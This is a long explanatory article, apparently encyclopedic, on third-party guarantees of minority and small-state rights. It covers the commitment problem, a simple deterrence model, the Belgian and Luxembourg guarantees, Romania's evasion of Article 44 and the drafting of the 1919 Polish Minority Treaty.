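# Minority protection treaties and third-party guarantees of weaker parties' rights

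## What a third-party guarantee is meant to do

A third-party guarantee is an outside power's promise to make a strong party keep its word to a weak one. States have given such guarantees to small neighbors, divided islands, and religious and national minorities. The largest attempt came after the First World War, when the League of Nations guaranteed the rights of minorities in countries from Finland to Iraq. That system had collapsed by 1939, but outside powers kept giving guarantees, and in late 2026 diplomats were still arguing over them for Ukraine and Cyprus.

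Albania is a typical example. It became independent in 1913, with a Greek-speaking population in the south, and joined the League in December 1920. In October 1921 its representative signed a declaration that members of minorities would have an equal right to maintain and found schools at their own expense and to use their own language in them. The League placed this promise under its guarantee. In 1933 the Albanian National Assembly rewrote the constitution and ordered every private school in the country to close. The League received petitions, and the dispute went to its court, the Permanent Court of International Justice. In *Minority Schools in Albania* (1935), the court rejected, by eight votes to three, Albania's defense that banning all private schools treated everyone alike.

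### The commitment problem

A minority has reason to doubt a government's promise to protect its schools from the day the promise is made. A new state makes the promise while it still wants recognition, a border or membership in the League of Nations. Ten years later it has what it wanted. The schools now stand in the way of a national curriculum, most voters would be glad to see them go, and the minority has neither the votes nor the weapons to save them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Nobody believes the promise, because the stronger party will later gain by breaking it and nothing will stop it. The government's sincerity when it signs hardly helps, since the minority has to reckon with whoever governs in ten years' time.

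A minority that expects betrayal may keep its weapons, seek a foreign protector or fight while it still can, even where a settlement would leave everyone better off. The political scientist Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, suggests that some wars see so little serious bargaining because the deals both sides would prefer are unenforceable. He cites Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of revolutions, in which the poor are strong only occasionally and revolt while they can because the rich cannot commit to keep redistributing once that strength has passed. Powell (2006) extends the idea to disputes over things that cannot be divided. He argues that these are also commitment problems, since the rivals could draw lots for the prize if each trusted the loser to accept the result.

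The difficulty is greatest at the end of a civil war. Two states that make peace can keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, but a government and its rebels have to merge their forces. Walter (1997) points out in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that carrying out the treaty therefore strips each side of the means to enforce it. Negotiators can spread disarmament over many stages, but they cannot avoid it. A plan that is 95 percent safe may still look too dangerous to people who would die if it failed, and new institutions shared with recent enemies do not reassure them. Walter's answer is an outsider who makes cheating less rewarding than compliance. Most minorities, unlike the rebels she describes, have never had an army to bargain with, so they depend more on the outsider, though a quarrel over schools seldom puts their survival at stake.

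The guarantor is the outsider. The bound party (or bound state) is the stronger party whose conduct the guarantee is meant to restrain, and the protected party is the weaker one whose rights or safety it is meant to secure. In the Albanian case, the League was the guarantor, Albania was the bound state, and the country's minorities were the protected party. As is usual for minorities, they had signed nothing.

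International law has no agreed definition of "minority", according to UNSSC's *Who Are Minorities?*, a training text from the United Nations staff college, though such groups typically lack dominance in a country's economic, political, social or cultural life. In *Effective promotion of the Declaration on the Rights of Persons*, de Varennes (2019), the UN's Special Rapporteur on minority issues, proposed a working definition of a minority as a group that makes up less than half of a state's whole population and whose members share a culture, a religion, a language or some combination of these. Members need not be citizens under his definition. The promises of 1919 were narrower in this respect, because the rights to schools and to equal treatment as a minority went to a state's own nationals.

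Many minorities also have a kin state, a state whose majority shares their nationality, language or religion. Pampolina (2018), in *Finding the Balance between Great Potential and Great Tension*, contrasts the kin state with the "host state" where the minority lives. Greece was the kin state of the Greek-speakers in Albania. Some minorities, such as the Jews of interwar Poland, had none.

### A model with five quantities

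A few symbols make it easier to see what a guarantor has to change. Let *g* be what the bound party gains by breaking its promise, *s* the penalty it suffers if the guarantor acts, and *q* the chance that the guarantor does act. The bound party breaks its promise when

*g* > *q* × *s*.

With no guarantor *q* is zero, and any gain at all is enough. The guarantor makes a calculation of its own. It has a stake *v* in seeing the promise kept and faces a cost *c* if it acts, and it acts only when

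*v* > *c*.

The two conditions meet in *q*, which is the bound party's estimate of how likely *v* is to exceed *c* when the day comes.

If a government would gain 10 (*g*) by closing a minority's schools and lose 40 (*s*) if the guarantor cut off its foreign loans, it will keep the schools open as long as it puts *q*, the probability that the guarantor acts, above 10/40, or 0.25. If the guarantor's stake is 12 and the government thinks a loan ban is equally likely to cost the guarantor any amount from 0 to 20, there is a 60 percent chance that the cost is below the stake. *q* is then 0.6, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 40 = 24, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the government keeps the schools open. The table shows how the same promise fares as the guarantor's circumstances change, with *g* held at 10 and *s* at 40.

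| Situation | *v* | Range of *c* | *q* | *q* × *s* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of signature | 12 | 0 to 20 | 0.60 | 24 | Promise kept |
| Guarantor loses interest | 6 | 0 to 20 | 0.30 | 12 | Promise kept |
| Acting becomes costlier | 12 | 0 to 40 | 0.30 | 12 | Promise kept |
| Both together | 6 | 0 to 40 | 0.15 | 6 | Promise broken |

The treaty and the government's aims are the same in every row. Only the guarantor changes. It may have a new cabinet, a slump at home or a rearmed rival next door. As the middle rows show, a guarantee can lose half its force without any visible change in the government's behavior, so a long record of compliance is weak evidence that the guarantee still has more force than it needs.

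A penalty above about 67 would be enough if *q* stayed at 0.15, but heavier penalties usually cost more to impose. If the guarantor moved from a loan ban to a blockade, and this doubled both the penalty (to 80) and the range of possible costs (0 to 80), *q* would fall to 0.075 and the expected penalty would still be 6.

Walter's conditions for a believable guarantee fit the symbols fairly well. The outside state must have its own interest in the promise (*v*), from old colonial ties, strategy, investments or alliances. It must be willing and able to use enough force to punish a violator, which bears on *s*. It must also be able to show its resolve beforehand, which raises *q*. Walter's examples are Syria, which kept enough troops in Lebanon to deter aggression without reinforcements, and Britain, which used a military trip wire in Zimbabwe. When troops are already in place, part of *c* has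 been incurred in advance, and an attack on them would raise *v*.

The model leaves out a lot. A government in the grip of a nationalist movement may value closing foreign-language schools so highly that no realistic penalty can match *g*. Walter similarly cautions that an outside guarantee will not end a war that the combatants would rather continue. The model also treats each promise in isolation, but when a guarantor lets one breach pass, every other bound state that sees this will lower its own estimate of *q*. Later statistical studies have tried to measure some of these effects.

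### The League in outline

The League of Nations' founding treaty, the Covenant, set up an Assembly, a Council and a Secretariat. Every member had one vote in the Assembly. The Council was a much smaller executive body. The leading Allied powers held seats on it by right, and the Assembly chose four other members, a number that could be increased. The Secretariat was the permanent staff at Geneva, led by a Secretary-General. The Covenant also provided for a Permanent Court of International Justice, which could judge disputes that states brought to it and give advisory opinions when the Council or the Assembly asked for them.

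From 1919 on, states accepted duties to their minorities in treaties and declarations guaranteed by the League of Nations. Both kinds of document are called minority treaties, and the League's Council supervised them. Albania's declaration very closely follows the earliest of them, Poland's treaty of June 28, 1919.

### Four choices in the design of a guarantee

The drafters of any guarantee have to decide who may complain. The protected party knows most about a breach but also has the most reason to exaggerate it. Article 12 of the *Treaty between the Principal Allied and Associated Powers and Poland* (US State Department, 1919) let any member of the Council bring a breach, or the danger of one, to the Council's attention. Minorities could send petitions to Geneva, but these only informed the Council, and a Council member had to take the matter up.

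Someone must then decide whether a breach has occurred. A bound party that judges itself will rarely find one, and it may have a respectable argument. In the Albanian case, three of the eleven judges declined to reject the government's plea. A guarantor that judges will be tempted to let the convenience of acting influence its finding on whether the state broke its promise, whereas a court can treat the two questions separately. Under Article 12, the Council could act on its own view of the matter, and a Council member that disagreed with Poland on a point of law or fact could take the dispute to the Permanent Court for a final decision.

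These procedures directly affect *q*. The 0.6 in the first row of the table applies to a guarantor that hears of every breach and recognizes it. If only half of all breaches reach the guarantor, and it accepts only half of those as proven, *q* drops to 0.15, as low as in the last row, even though the guarantor is just as willing to act.

When a treaty has more than one guarantor, the drafters must also say whether each has to act even if the others do not. Under a several guarantee, each does. A collective guarantee, on one reading of the term, obliges the guarantors to act only together, which is how Britain read the guarantee it gave Luxembourg in 1867. The choice greatly affects the chance of enforcement. If each of four guarantors has an independent 60 percent chance of being willing to act, the chance that all four are willing is 0.6⁴, about 13 percent, while the chance that at least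 one is willing is 1 − 0.4⁴, about 97 percent. Real guarantors do not decide independently. Each may hold back in the hope that another will act, which lowers the chance that at least one is willing, and a determined leader may bring the rest along, which raises the chance that all are.

The League Council's guarantee was largely collective. The Council's decisions normally required the agreement of every member at the meeting. The Covenant also entitled any League member without a Council seat to sit as a member while the Council considered matters specially affecting it, so an accused state had a vote on its own case.

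The remaining choice is the penalty. The Covenant's automatic sanction, a complete break in trade and finance, applied only to members that went to war in breach of their undertakings, so it did not cover breaches such as closing a school. If a state failed to carry out a judgment, the Council was to propose what steps to take. Poland accepted that the Council could respond to breaches of the minority clauses with "such action" and "such direction" as it might think proper and effective. This wording let the Council fit its response to the case, but it gave governments very little basis for estimating *s*. Guarantors can also provide verification and operational support, which *Window for Peace* (Dwyer, 2017) lists alongside enforcement. In the model, verification raises *q* by bringing breaches to light, and practical help can lower *g* by making the promise easier to keep.

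### The idle guarantor and the self-interested one

The League had years of warning that Albania might close its private schools. In talks with the Secretariat in 1923, Albania's representative mentioned a draft law that would allow no private schools, and he defended it on the same ground that his government later argued in court. The Secretariat sent the Council a memorandum on the talks in May 1924. The Council took no decision on it, and in January 1935 the Spanish representative told his colleagues that they had not dealt with the matter since. The delay was partly excusable, because the plan lay dormant for years and the Albanian constitution of 1928 expressly allowed private schools under state control. Still, the Council could have objected most easily in 1924, before any government had staked its prestige on the closures. Albania even maintained afterwards that the head of the Secretariat's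 Minorities Section had shared its view in 1923, though the Permanent Court of International Justice received no document to support this.

Neither the Council nor its members had broken any rule. Members had a right but no duty to raise a breach, and the provision that the Council "may" act did not oblige it to. A guarantor loses little by doing nothing, but the harm to the protected party can be great, especially if it gave up its weapons or turned down other protectors because it believed the guarantee. Such a party may end up worse off than if nobody had promised it anything.

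A guarantor can also be too eager. The right to complain on a minority's behalf is a right to interfere in another country, and a state may use it to win territory, trade concessions or approval at home. The condition *v* > *c* can hold even if *v* does not consist of concern for the protected party. Kin states attract this suspicion most. According to *National Minorities in Inter-State Relations*, a book from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, states that act unilaterally to protect "their kin" abroad risk political tension or even violence. Outsiders find it hard to judge a state's motives. In 1921 Greece asked for a wider promise from Albania than the standard one, including the church, school and legal privileges that the Sultans had granted to non-Muslims. Greece may have wanted only to look after fellow Greeks, or it may have wanted a foothold in Albania. The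 Council kept to substantially the same protection as elsewhere and left out Greek proposals that went beyond the general principles of the treaties.

Abuse by the guarantor damages deterrence as well as peace. In the case in the first row of the table, suppose the government believes there is a 0.4 probability that the guarantor would find a pretext to punish it even if it kept every promise. Its expected penalty is then 16 if it keeps its promises and 24 if it breaks them. Closing the schools adds only 8 to the expected penalty and brings in 10, so the government closes them.

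The remedies for idleness and abuse conflict with each other. A distant power with nothing to gain in the region is impartial, but its *v* is small, so it will often fail to act. The kin state will usually care enough to act, but it also has the most to gain from a quarrel.

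## Guarantees before 1914: Belgium, Luxembourg and the Jews of Romania

Before the League of Nations, guarantees came from the great powers of Europe. Each government decided for itself whether someone had broken a promise and whether to act, because no council or court handled complaints. The powers guaranteed the neutrality of Belgium in 1839 and of Luxembourg in 1867, and in 1878 they made religious equality a condition of Romania's independence. Britain went to war over Belgium in 1914 but did nothing for Luxembourg, and the Jews of Romania still lacked equality when the war began.

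### Belgium's guarantee of 1839

Belgium broke away from the Kingdom of the Netherlands in 1830. It had a coast opposite England and lay between France and the German states, and none of the great powers wanted another to control it. In the Treaty of London of April 19, 1839, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia accepted Belgium as an independent and permanently neutral state, and Belgium undertook to stay neutral toward all other states. The five powers guaranteed these terms but did not make clear whether each had to enforce them if the others did not.

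France and Prussia, the states most likely to invade Belgium, were both guarantors and parties bound by the guarantee. If Belgium needed the guarantee, it would therefore probably need it against at least one of its guarantors.

In 1832 Belgium asked the five powers that had guaranteed an earlier version of the settlement, from 1831, to put it in possession of territory the settlement assigned to it. Lord Derby, Britain's prime minister, recalled the episode in the House of Lords in 1867, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. He regarded the guarantee as several, meaning that it bound each power separately, but only France and Britain sent ships and troops. Prussia, Russia and Austria declined to use force.

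### Luxembourg and Lord Derby's doctrine

Derby brought up Belgium because of a quarrel over its smaller neighbor, Luxembourg. The grand duchy belonged to the Dutch king, but a Prussian garrison held its fortress. In 1867 France tried to buy the duchy, Prussia objected, and France insisted that the garrison leave. In a speech to the House of Commons on June 14, recorded in Hansard, the foreign secretary, Derby's son Lord Stanley, said Prussia had agreed to withdraw only if the powers guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality. He said he disliked the idea so much that he hesitated for two or three days, but was certain that refusing would break up the peace conference in London and bring on a war. The treaty of May 11, 1867 placed the duchy's neutrality under the "collective guarantee" of the signatories, except Belgium, which was itself neutral.

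The government then explained that it had promised little. Derby told the Lords that the guarantee was collective rather than several, so no party had to act alone, and that if one of the guarantors violated Luxembourg's neutrality, the others could choose whether to respond. Britain therefore had a right, but no duty, to fight for Luxembourg. Stanley called this "limited liability".

Derby had a good precedent in two treaties from 1856. In March of that year, seven powers promised to respect the territory of the Ottoman Empire and guaranteed that promise "in common". Fifteen days later, three of them, Britain, France and Austria, signed a second treaty that guaranteed the same thing "jointly and severally" and made any breach a cause for war. Derby argued that the second treaty would have been unnecessary if the first had bound each power individually. He also pointed out that Britain had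 no army capable of holding Luxembourg against a continental power, and that an obligation to act alone would require Britain to fight both France and Prussia if both invaded.

Derby's critics largely accepted his reading of the treaty's wording but objected to its consequences. *The "Collective Guarantee"*, published in the London weekly The Spectator a week after the treaty, observed that Britain would be bound to defend Luxembourg against the emperor of China but released as soon as France or Prussia seized it. It warned that such treaties would give weak states a false sense of security. Lord Houghton, who had demanded the explanation from Derby, quoted an Oxford professor of international law who made a similar point. Earl Russell, a former prime minister, accepted that Derby was technically right but thought Britain would have a moral duty to respond if another guarantor appealed for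 help. He reported that Prussians were already saying it was no use signing a treaty with England. In July, The Spectator noted that Derby now limited his claim to the "technical" duty and left the moral one open.

The Duke of Argyll offered a more workable reading. He thought that if one guarantor broke the treaty and the others jointly called on Britain, Britain would be legally bound to join them. On this reading, the violator's own breach could not cancel Britain's duty, though the duty still depended on all the other guarantors agreeing to act. Derby's doctrine left Britain free to act, so an invader could not be certain that Britain would stay out. But Argyll noted that a future cabinet might read the treaty differently, so neither Luxembourg nor its neighbors could tell how far they could rely on the guarantee.

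### Gladstone's treaties of 1870

France and Prussia went to war after all in July 1870. A draft treaty that surfaced in the same weeks showed that they had earlier discussed ending Belgian independence. The Spectator reported Russell as saying he felt as if he had overheard two friends planning to burgle a third, whom he was bound to assist. He said he could not imagine a more specific obligation than Britain's to Belgium. The new prime minister, William Gladstone, was less sure, and said in another debate that week that Europe no longer accepted, in The Spectator's words, a "stringent theory of guarantees".

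France and Prussia had both promised to respect Belgian neutrality, but each considered itself released if the other violated it first, so a single incursion would have left neither bound. Gladstone told the Commons on August 8, as Hansard records, that his government had offered the two sides identical treaties on July 30 to remove this weakness. Britain would join France in defending Belgian neutrality with naval and military forces if Prussia violated it, and would join Prussia if France violated it. Britain would take no part in the war beyond Belgium's borders. The treaties were to last until twelve months after the peace, when the parties would again rely on the treaty of 1839 alone. Prussia signed first and France soon afterward.

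Two days later Gladstone explained to the Commons why the old treaty was not enough (Hansard). Britain might have had to defend Belgium under that treaty without any assurance of support, but now it would have one of the two belligerent armies on its side. In the model, this lowered *c*, the cost of acting, and raised *s*, since an invader would add Britain to an enemy it was already fighting. It also made *q* easier to estimate, because the government had stated in advance exactly what it would do. Gladstone did not ask Belgium to approve the plan because he feared putting it in a false position if one of the belligerents refused.

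The Liberal member Osborne opposed the scheme. He said that if the treaty of 1839 was worth anything, a second one was unnecessary and weakened the first. He also thought it absurd to promise to fight inside Belgium and nowhere else, a doubt that the opposition leader, Benjamin Disraeli, shared. Asked what would happen if both armies entered Belgium, Gladstone replied that he relied on the two powers' good faith, and that they were less likely to combine against Belgium now than before the treaties.

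Neither side invaded Belgium. The treaties probably helped, because they gave each belligerent a reason to stay out whatever the other did. But they came under little pressure. Another member, White, said during the debate that Belgium had only ever feared France. Soon afterwards, France was fighting for its survival on its own soil.

### August 1914

In 1914 the British cabinet considered repeating Gladstone's method of offering new treaties. Young's *Lewis Harcourt's Journal of the 1914 War Crisis* publishes the notes that Harcourt, the colonial secretary, took of the discussion on July 29. Ministers wondered whether the 1839 guarantee was joint or several, whether it bound Britain if the other guarantors ignored it, and what to do if Belgium did not want help. They recalled that the government's legal advisers had judged the guarantee several in 1870. Germany might take an offer of new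 treaties as a sign that Britain meant to stay out of the war, and France would take it as an unfriendly act. Young's *Emotions and the British Government's Decision for War in 1914* recounts that the cabinet decided the question was more one of policy than of legal obligation.

Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality. France said it would. The German foreign minister doubted he could answer without disclosing part of Germany's campaign plan. On August 1 Grey warned the German ambassador that if only one side violated Belgium's neutrality, it would be "extremely difficult to restrain public feeling" in Britain, according to his telegram in *A Popular History of The Great War*. This warning was much vaguer than what Gladstone had told the belligerents in 1870.

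The Germans invaded Luxembourg first. Grey looked into the 1867 treaty and concluded, as Derby had, that it was a collective guarantee and that its violation did not oblige Britain to act (quoted in *A Popular History of The Great War*). On August 2 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, noted that Luxembourg's neutrality was gone and that he was waiting to see whether Belgium's would go too (*Asquith's notes, 2 August 1914*). Germany demanded free passage through Belgium, the Belgians refused, and German troops invaded. Britain declared war on August 4.

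Grey's speech of August 3, in Hansard (1914), appealed both to Britain's promise and to its self-interest. He called the treaty the "governing factor", but he also read out Gladstone's statement that a guarantee does not bind regardless of circumstances, an odd thing to quote if he had wanted to rest his case on law. He then warned of a Europe in which France had lost its standing as a great power and Belgium, Holland and Denmark had fallen in turn under a single dominant neighbor. If Britain ran away from its "obligations of honour and interest", he said, it would lose the respect that made its strength worth having.

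In private, ministers talked mostly about interests. Young's article on the cabinet's emotions quotes Walter Runciman, who could not tolerate a German fleet in the English Channel, and Reginald McKenna, who believed that Britain was committed to France. Herbert Samuel feared that if the cabinet split, a coalition or a Conservative government would take over and go to war anyway. He had reason to fear this, because on August 2 the Conservative leaders had written to Asquith offering to support him in backing France and Russia. Brock (2014) points out that their letter did not mention Belgium.

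But strategic interest had not been enough to persuade the cabinet. According to the Parliamentary Archives' *Cabinet Notes of David Lloyd George*, before the Germans crossed the Belgian border the cabinet had no majority for declaring war, even if Germany attacked France. The treaty and the importance of the Belgian coast did not change between July 29 and August 4, but in that time Germany attacked a small country that Britain had promised to protect. Young argues that rising anger at Germany's behavior contributed to the decision to fight. The guarantee seems to have allowed reluctant ministers to support a war that some of their colleagues wanted for other reasons. If Samuel was right about the alternative, the guarantee may have had more influence on who led Britain into the war, and how united they were, than on whether Britain fought.

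Luxembourg is a poor control case. Its guarantee was legally weaker than Belgium's, but Britain also had much less at stake in an inland duchy, so it had both legal and strategic reasons to do nothing.

Britain kept its word to Belgium, but the guarantee had not prevented the invasion. Germany's gain (*g*) was a fast route into France, and Germany had some reason to discount the penalty. Harcourt noted a report that opinion in Berlin was that Britain would intervene too late to matter.

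### Article 44 of the Treaty of Berlin

An invasion is easy to see, but when a state mistreats people inside its own borders, an outsider has to find out what is happening and then persuade a sovereign government to change its laws. *Defending the Rights of Others*, Carole Fink's history of minority protection, describes earlier clauses on religious freedom as largely unenforceable, because strong states resisted interference and even Britain preferred order in the East to fighting for other people's rights.

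In 1856 France proposed equal civil and political rights for all inhabitants of Moldavia and Wallachia, the principalities that became Romania, but the powers backed down when the local princes protested. A compromise in 1858 reserved political rights for Christians and let the legislature extend them to others. The constitution of 1866 then treated Jews as foreigners because they were not Christians (Matikainen 2006, *Great Britain, British Jews, and the International Protection of Romanian Jews, 1900–1914*). Most had no other country to protect them. After a mob plundered a synagogue in Galați in 1868, Austria's consul obtained compensation for the thirty injured people who were Austrian subjects, but the Jews who had no foreign protector received nothing.

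In 1878, after Russia had defeated the Ottoman Empire, a congress in Berlin redrew the map of the Balkans. Romania had declared independence during the war and needed the powers to recognize it. The French foreign minister, William Waddington, proposed a condition for recognition, and the powers adopted it. Under Article 44 of the treaty (text in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Treaty of Berlin, 1878*), nobody in Romania could use a person's religion as a ground for excluding them from civil and political rights, public office or any profession. Article 43 recognized independence subject to this condition and one other, the return of southern Bessarabia to Russia.

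Romania gave up the land, a single public act that would have been hard to fake. Equality depended on what officials did every day, and Article 44 appointed nobody to monitor them. It provided no procedure for complaints and no penalty except the withholding of recognition. Bulgaria and Serbia still carried out similar articles loyally, according to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Berlin Congress*. In Romania, however, Jews made up a far larger share of the population than in any Western country, and many politicians feared their economic influence. Silvestru (2008), in *Opportunistic Politicking and "Necessary Nationalism" in Romania*, argues that party maneuvering, as well as nationalism, kept the issue at the center of public life. A Romanian leader who gave way to the powers would have lost support at home.

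### How Romania evaded the condition

Romania evaded Article 44 by classing Jews as foreigners in law. The article prohibited exclusion on grounds of religion, but every state may deny foreigners the vote. Romania could therefore exclude nearly all Jews and maintain that their religion was not the reason.

In October 1879 the Romanian parliament revised Article 7 of the constitution accordingly. The new text began by stating, in terms close to the treaty's, that religious differences were no obstacle to civil and political rights. It then set out how a foreigner of any religion could become a Romanian citizen. Applicants had to declare their capital, occupation and place of residence, live in the country for ten more years and prove themselves useful to it. Parliament could waive the ten years for people who had founded large businesses or brought in useful inventions, and for those born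 and raised in Romania to parents settled there, whose families had never been under a foreign power's protection.

The waiver covered a great many native-born Jews, but another clause required each applicant, however long the family had lived in the country, to be naturalized by a separate act of parliament. The one exception was for veterans of the war of independence, 883 of whom became citizens together. They made up about 0.35 percent of a Jewish population of some 250,000. Only citizens could buy rural land.

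According to Hansard, Serjeant Simon, a British member of parliament, told the government on February 23, 1880, that some 200,000 of Romania's Jews were natives, but that the categories in the new law covered at most 2,000 people. The chancellor of the exchequer answered that Romania had put "substantially the language of the Treaty" into its constitution, which was true of the opening principle. He added that the government trusted Romania's assurances that it would apply the change in a liberal spirit, and that Britain, France and Germany had already recognized Romania's independence.

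### Why the powers gave way

The seven signatories had different aims from the start. Austria-Hungary had a separate treaty protecting its own Jewish subjects and wanted to restore normal relations quickly. Russia could hardly object to restrictions that resembled its own, and Turkey was in no position to protest. Italy demanded full liberty of conscience but recognized Romania before Germany, France and Britain did. By 1879 enforcing the condition depended on those three.

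Germany was the firmest of them, for reasons that had little to do with Jews. In Matikainen's account, the German entrepreneur Bethel Henry Strousberg won a concession to build Romanian railways in 1868. Two years later he could not pay investors their interest, and he and the Romanians quarreled over who owed it. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck asked two bankers, Gerson Bleichröder and Adolph Hansemann, to rescue the German money. Romania wanted to buy the railways cheaply. From the autumn of 1878 Bismarck posed as the champion of Article 44 and threatened to withhold recognition to get a better price. In the autumn of 1879 he formed an alliance with Austria, which wanted the matter closed. The Romanian parliament ratified the railway settlement on February 2, 1880, and Germany recognized Romania eighteen days later, together with Britain and France. The German shareholders received securities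 backed by mortgages on the railways and by revenue from the state tobacco monopoly.

Historians have disagreed over the details of Bismarck's role, but the episode fits the earlier warning about self-interested guarantors. He pressed Romania harder than the others did because his *v* was large, but it consisted of railway bonds. Once Romania had satisfied the bondholders, he no longer needed the condition.

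Britain and France had less reason to hold out alone. The French government persuaded itself that emancipation would come gradually. Britain wanted a commercial treaty and signed one as soon as it had recognized Romania. It had for a time favored full citizenship for Jews born in the country, who on Simon's figures made up four-fifths of the Jewish population, but it did not insist. Its diplomats told Romania that the new Article 7 did not completely fulfill the Treaty of Berlin, while the chancellor of the exchequer assured the Commons that it conformed.

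### After recognition

The powers promised to watch how Romania applied the law and hoped that it would naturalize more people in time. Romania's parliament individually naturalized only 85 Jews between 1880 and 1900, about four a year. At that rate, naturalizing the 200,000 native-born Jews would have taken about 50,000 years. The total was still only in the hundreds by 1914. Occasional foreign protests in the last decades of the century had no effect, and lawyers could now dispute whether recognizing Romania had ended the powers' right to intervene.

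The most prominent protest came from the United States, which had not signed the treaty. In 1902, when a new Romanian trades law threatened the livelihoods of Jewish craftsmen, the American secretary of state, John Hay, appealed to the powers that had signed. The United States had no rights under Article 44, so Hay argued on humanitarian grounds and complained that Romania was driving destitute emigrants to the United States. His note brought publicity but no joint intervention, and Romania's Jews became citizens only after the First World War. The British government agreed in principle that Romania ought to change its policy, but Matikainen finds that it would act only in concert with the other great powers. In practice, this gave Romania's Jews the kind of guarantee that Derby had described for Luxembourg.

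Withholding recognition is an unusual penalty because guarantors can impose it by doing nothing. Until February 1880, the powers' reluctance to act helped the Jews of Romania, because Romania had to move first and delay hurt it more than it hurt Germany or Britain. Once the powers had granted recognition, their reluctance protected Romania instead, because they could not realistically take recognition back and any further penalty would have required one of them to start a quarrel on behalf of people who were not its citizens.

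The negotiators of 1919 learned from this that a guarantor can use recognition as leverage only once. They too were dealing with new or enlarged states that wanted treaties signed and borders confirmed, and they would again have the most leverage before they signed. They therefore made citizenship an automatic right in the treaties, so that no parliament could grant it one person at a time, and looked for a guarantor whose authority would continue after recognition.

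## The Polish Minority Treaty of 1919, model for the rest

Poland signed the first minority treaty at Versailles on June 28, 1919, the same day as the peace treaty with Germany. Poland promised its minorities citizenship, equality before the law, freedom of worship and schools of their own, and accepted the League of Nations as guarantor. Later minority treaties copied much of its text.

### How the treaty came about

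The Paris peace conference was dividing the lands of the fallen empires among new and enlarged states, and no set of borders could give every people its own state. By the conference's count, Poland would take in more than 800,000 Germans. It also had about 3.5 million Jews, the largest Jewish community in Europe.

The matter became urgent when reports reached Paris that soldiers had attacked Jews at Pinsk and Vilna. According to the introduction to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Polish Documents on Foreign Policy* (2017), the European and American reaction to the pogroms had grave consequences for Poland, which needed the powers' help with its borders and its army. The powers also promised Germany on June 16 that they would protect the Germans handed over to other states, according to COJS's *June 16, 1919 Pogroms*, a page from an online archive of Jewish history.

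Jewish organizations had prepared for the peace conference, and the Delegation of the Jews of the British Empire described their lobbying in its report *The Peace Conference, Paris, 1919* (1920). In March 1914 British Jewish leaders had drafted a clause to close the loophole Romania had used to class its Jews as foreigners. In December 1918 they proposed a version of it for every new or enlarged state, and added a right for minorities to run their own religious, educational and charitable institutions. They argued that equal rights were not enough, because a majority could turn them into "an engine of majority tyranny". Albania's closure of all private schools in 1933 was a later example.

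The Jewish delegations were divided. The Zionists and the delegates from Eastern Europe wanted the powers to recognize the Jews as a separate nationality with its own political institutions, but the British and French Jewish delegates refused to join them. Two evenings of talks in April 1919 failed to produce a common program. Lucien Wolf, the secretary of the British Jewish delegation, nevertheless worked closely with Louis Marshall of the American Jewish Committee, who led the Eastern European group, and both men supplied the conference with drafting material.

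Wolf's delegation had hoped that the League's Covenant would oblige all members to respect religious liberty. A draft Article 21 would have done so, but the powers withdrew it. Ion Brătianu, Romania's prime minister, told the conference that the powers had thought it infringed state sovereignty. The United Nations study *The International Protection of Minorities Under the League of Nations* (1947) points out that the final Covenant does not mention minorities. Anyone who wanted a guarantee now had to get it from states individually.

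At the beginning of May the powers set up a Committee on New States to draft the treaties. It had very little time. COJS's *June 16, 1919 Refugees / Minority Rights* notes that the German delegation was already in Paris and that the British and American members dominated the committee's work. The powers also added Article 93 to the German peace treaty, in which Poland agreed to accept whatever minority provisions they thought necessary.

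### Poland's protests

Ignacy Paderewski, Poland's prime minister, objected to the treaty in a long memorandum in mid-June. The U.S. State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Held at President Wilson's House* (1919) for June 21 records the committee's reply, which concluded that he opposed any special treaty and that changing individual articles would therefore not satisfy him. The committee still changed several articles. Poland would not have to treat those on public schooling and on the Jews as fundamental law. Its German-speakers would have a right to public schooling in German only in formerly German territory, and Jews could not use the Sabbath to avoid military service.

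Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister and president of the conference, sent Paderewski the final text on June 24 with a covering letter. In the *Letter Addressed to M. Paderewski by the President of the Conference* (1919), Clemenceau began by claiming that the treaty was no "fresh departure". The great powers, he wrote, had long required new or enlarged states to accept certain principles of government in return for recognition. He cited the Congress of Berlin at length, along with conditions imposed on Greece and the Kingdom of the Netherlands. The Dutch precedent was unfortunate, since it concerned promises made in 1814 about the Belgian provinces, which broke away sixteen years later. Clemenceau may have owed some of this history to Wolf, who had circulated a collection of diplomatic documents in Paris to prove the same point.

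The claim was half true. The powers had often attached conditions to recognition, but most of these concerned religion and civil equality, and Clemenceau conceded that the new situation called for new provisions. He was more candid about the guarantor, admitting that the great powers' own guarantee under the old system had proved "in practice ineffective" and had given them a pretext for political interference. The League would now hold the guarantee, and a court would settle disputes. He added that Poland owed its independence to the powers' sacrifices and would depend on their support to keep its new territory.

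Paderewski made a last attempt on June 27, the day before the signing, asking that Poles left in Germany have the same rights as Germans in Poland. According to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Held at President Wilson's House* (1919) for that day, President Woodrow Wilson agreed that the claim was just but said it was too late to put it into the German treaty. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, advised Poland to appeal to the League later. He disliked strict reciprocity because extremists in each country could use the other's failings as an excuse for their own. Wilson suggested that the League might make equal treatment a condition of German membership. In the end Germany accepted minority obligations only in Upper Silesia.

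At the same meeting Fromageot, of the conference's drafting committee, warned the council that Poland could ratify the German treaty, collect its territory and then refuse to ratify the minority treaty. Paderewski said that the Polish parliament would certainly ratify, and the council took no action. This was trusting, given that its members had just cited the Congress of Berlin as their model, but the parliament did ratify on July 31.

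### What Poland promised

The articles on citizenship ruled out Romania's method of evasion. Under the text published by the US State Department, German, Austrian, Hungarian and Russian nationals who habitually lived in Polish territory when the treaty came into force became Polish automatically, "without the requirement of any formality". So did those born there to parents who habitually lived there, even if they themselves had since moved abroad. Anyone later born in Poland without another nationality would also be Polish. Adults could choose another nationality open to them. Those who did generally had a year to move to that country, but they could keep their land and take their belongings free of export duty.

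The treaty guaranteed life, liberty and the free exercise of religion to all inhabitants, including foreigners. It guaranteed Polish nationals equality before the law and equal civil and political rights, and specifically mentioned public employment and the professions. They could use any language in private, in business, in worship, in the press and at public meetings. Poland could have an official language, but it had to give people who did not speak Polish "adequate facilities" to use their own language in court.

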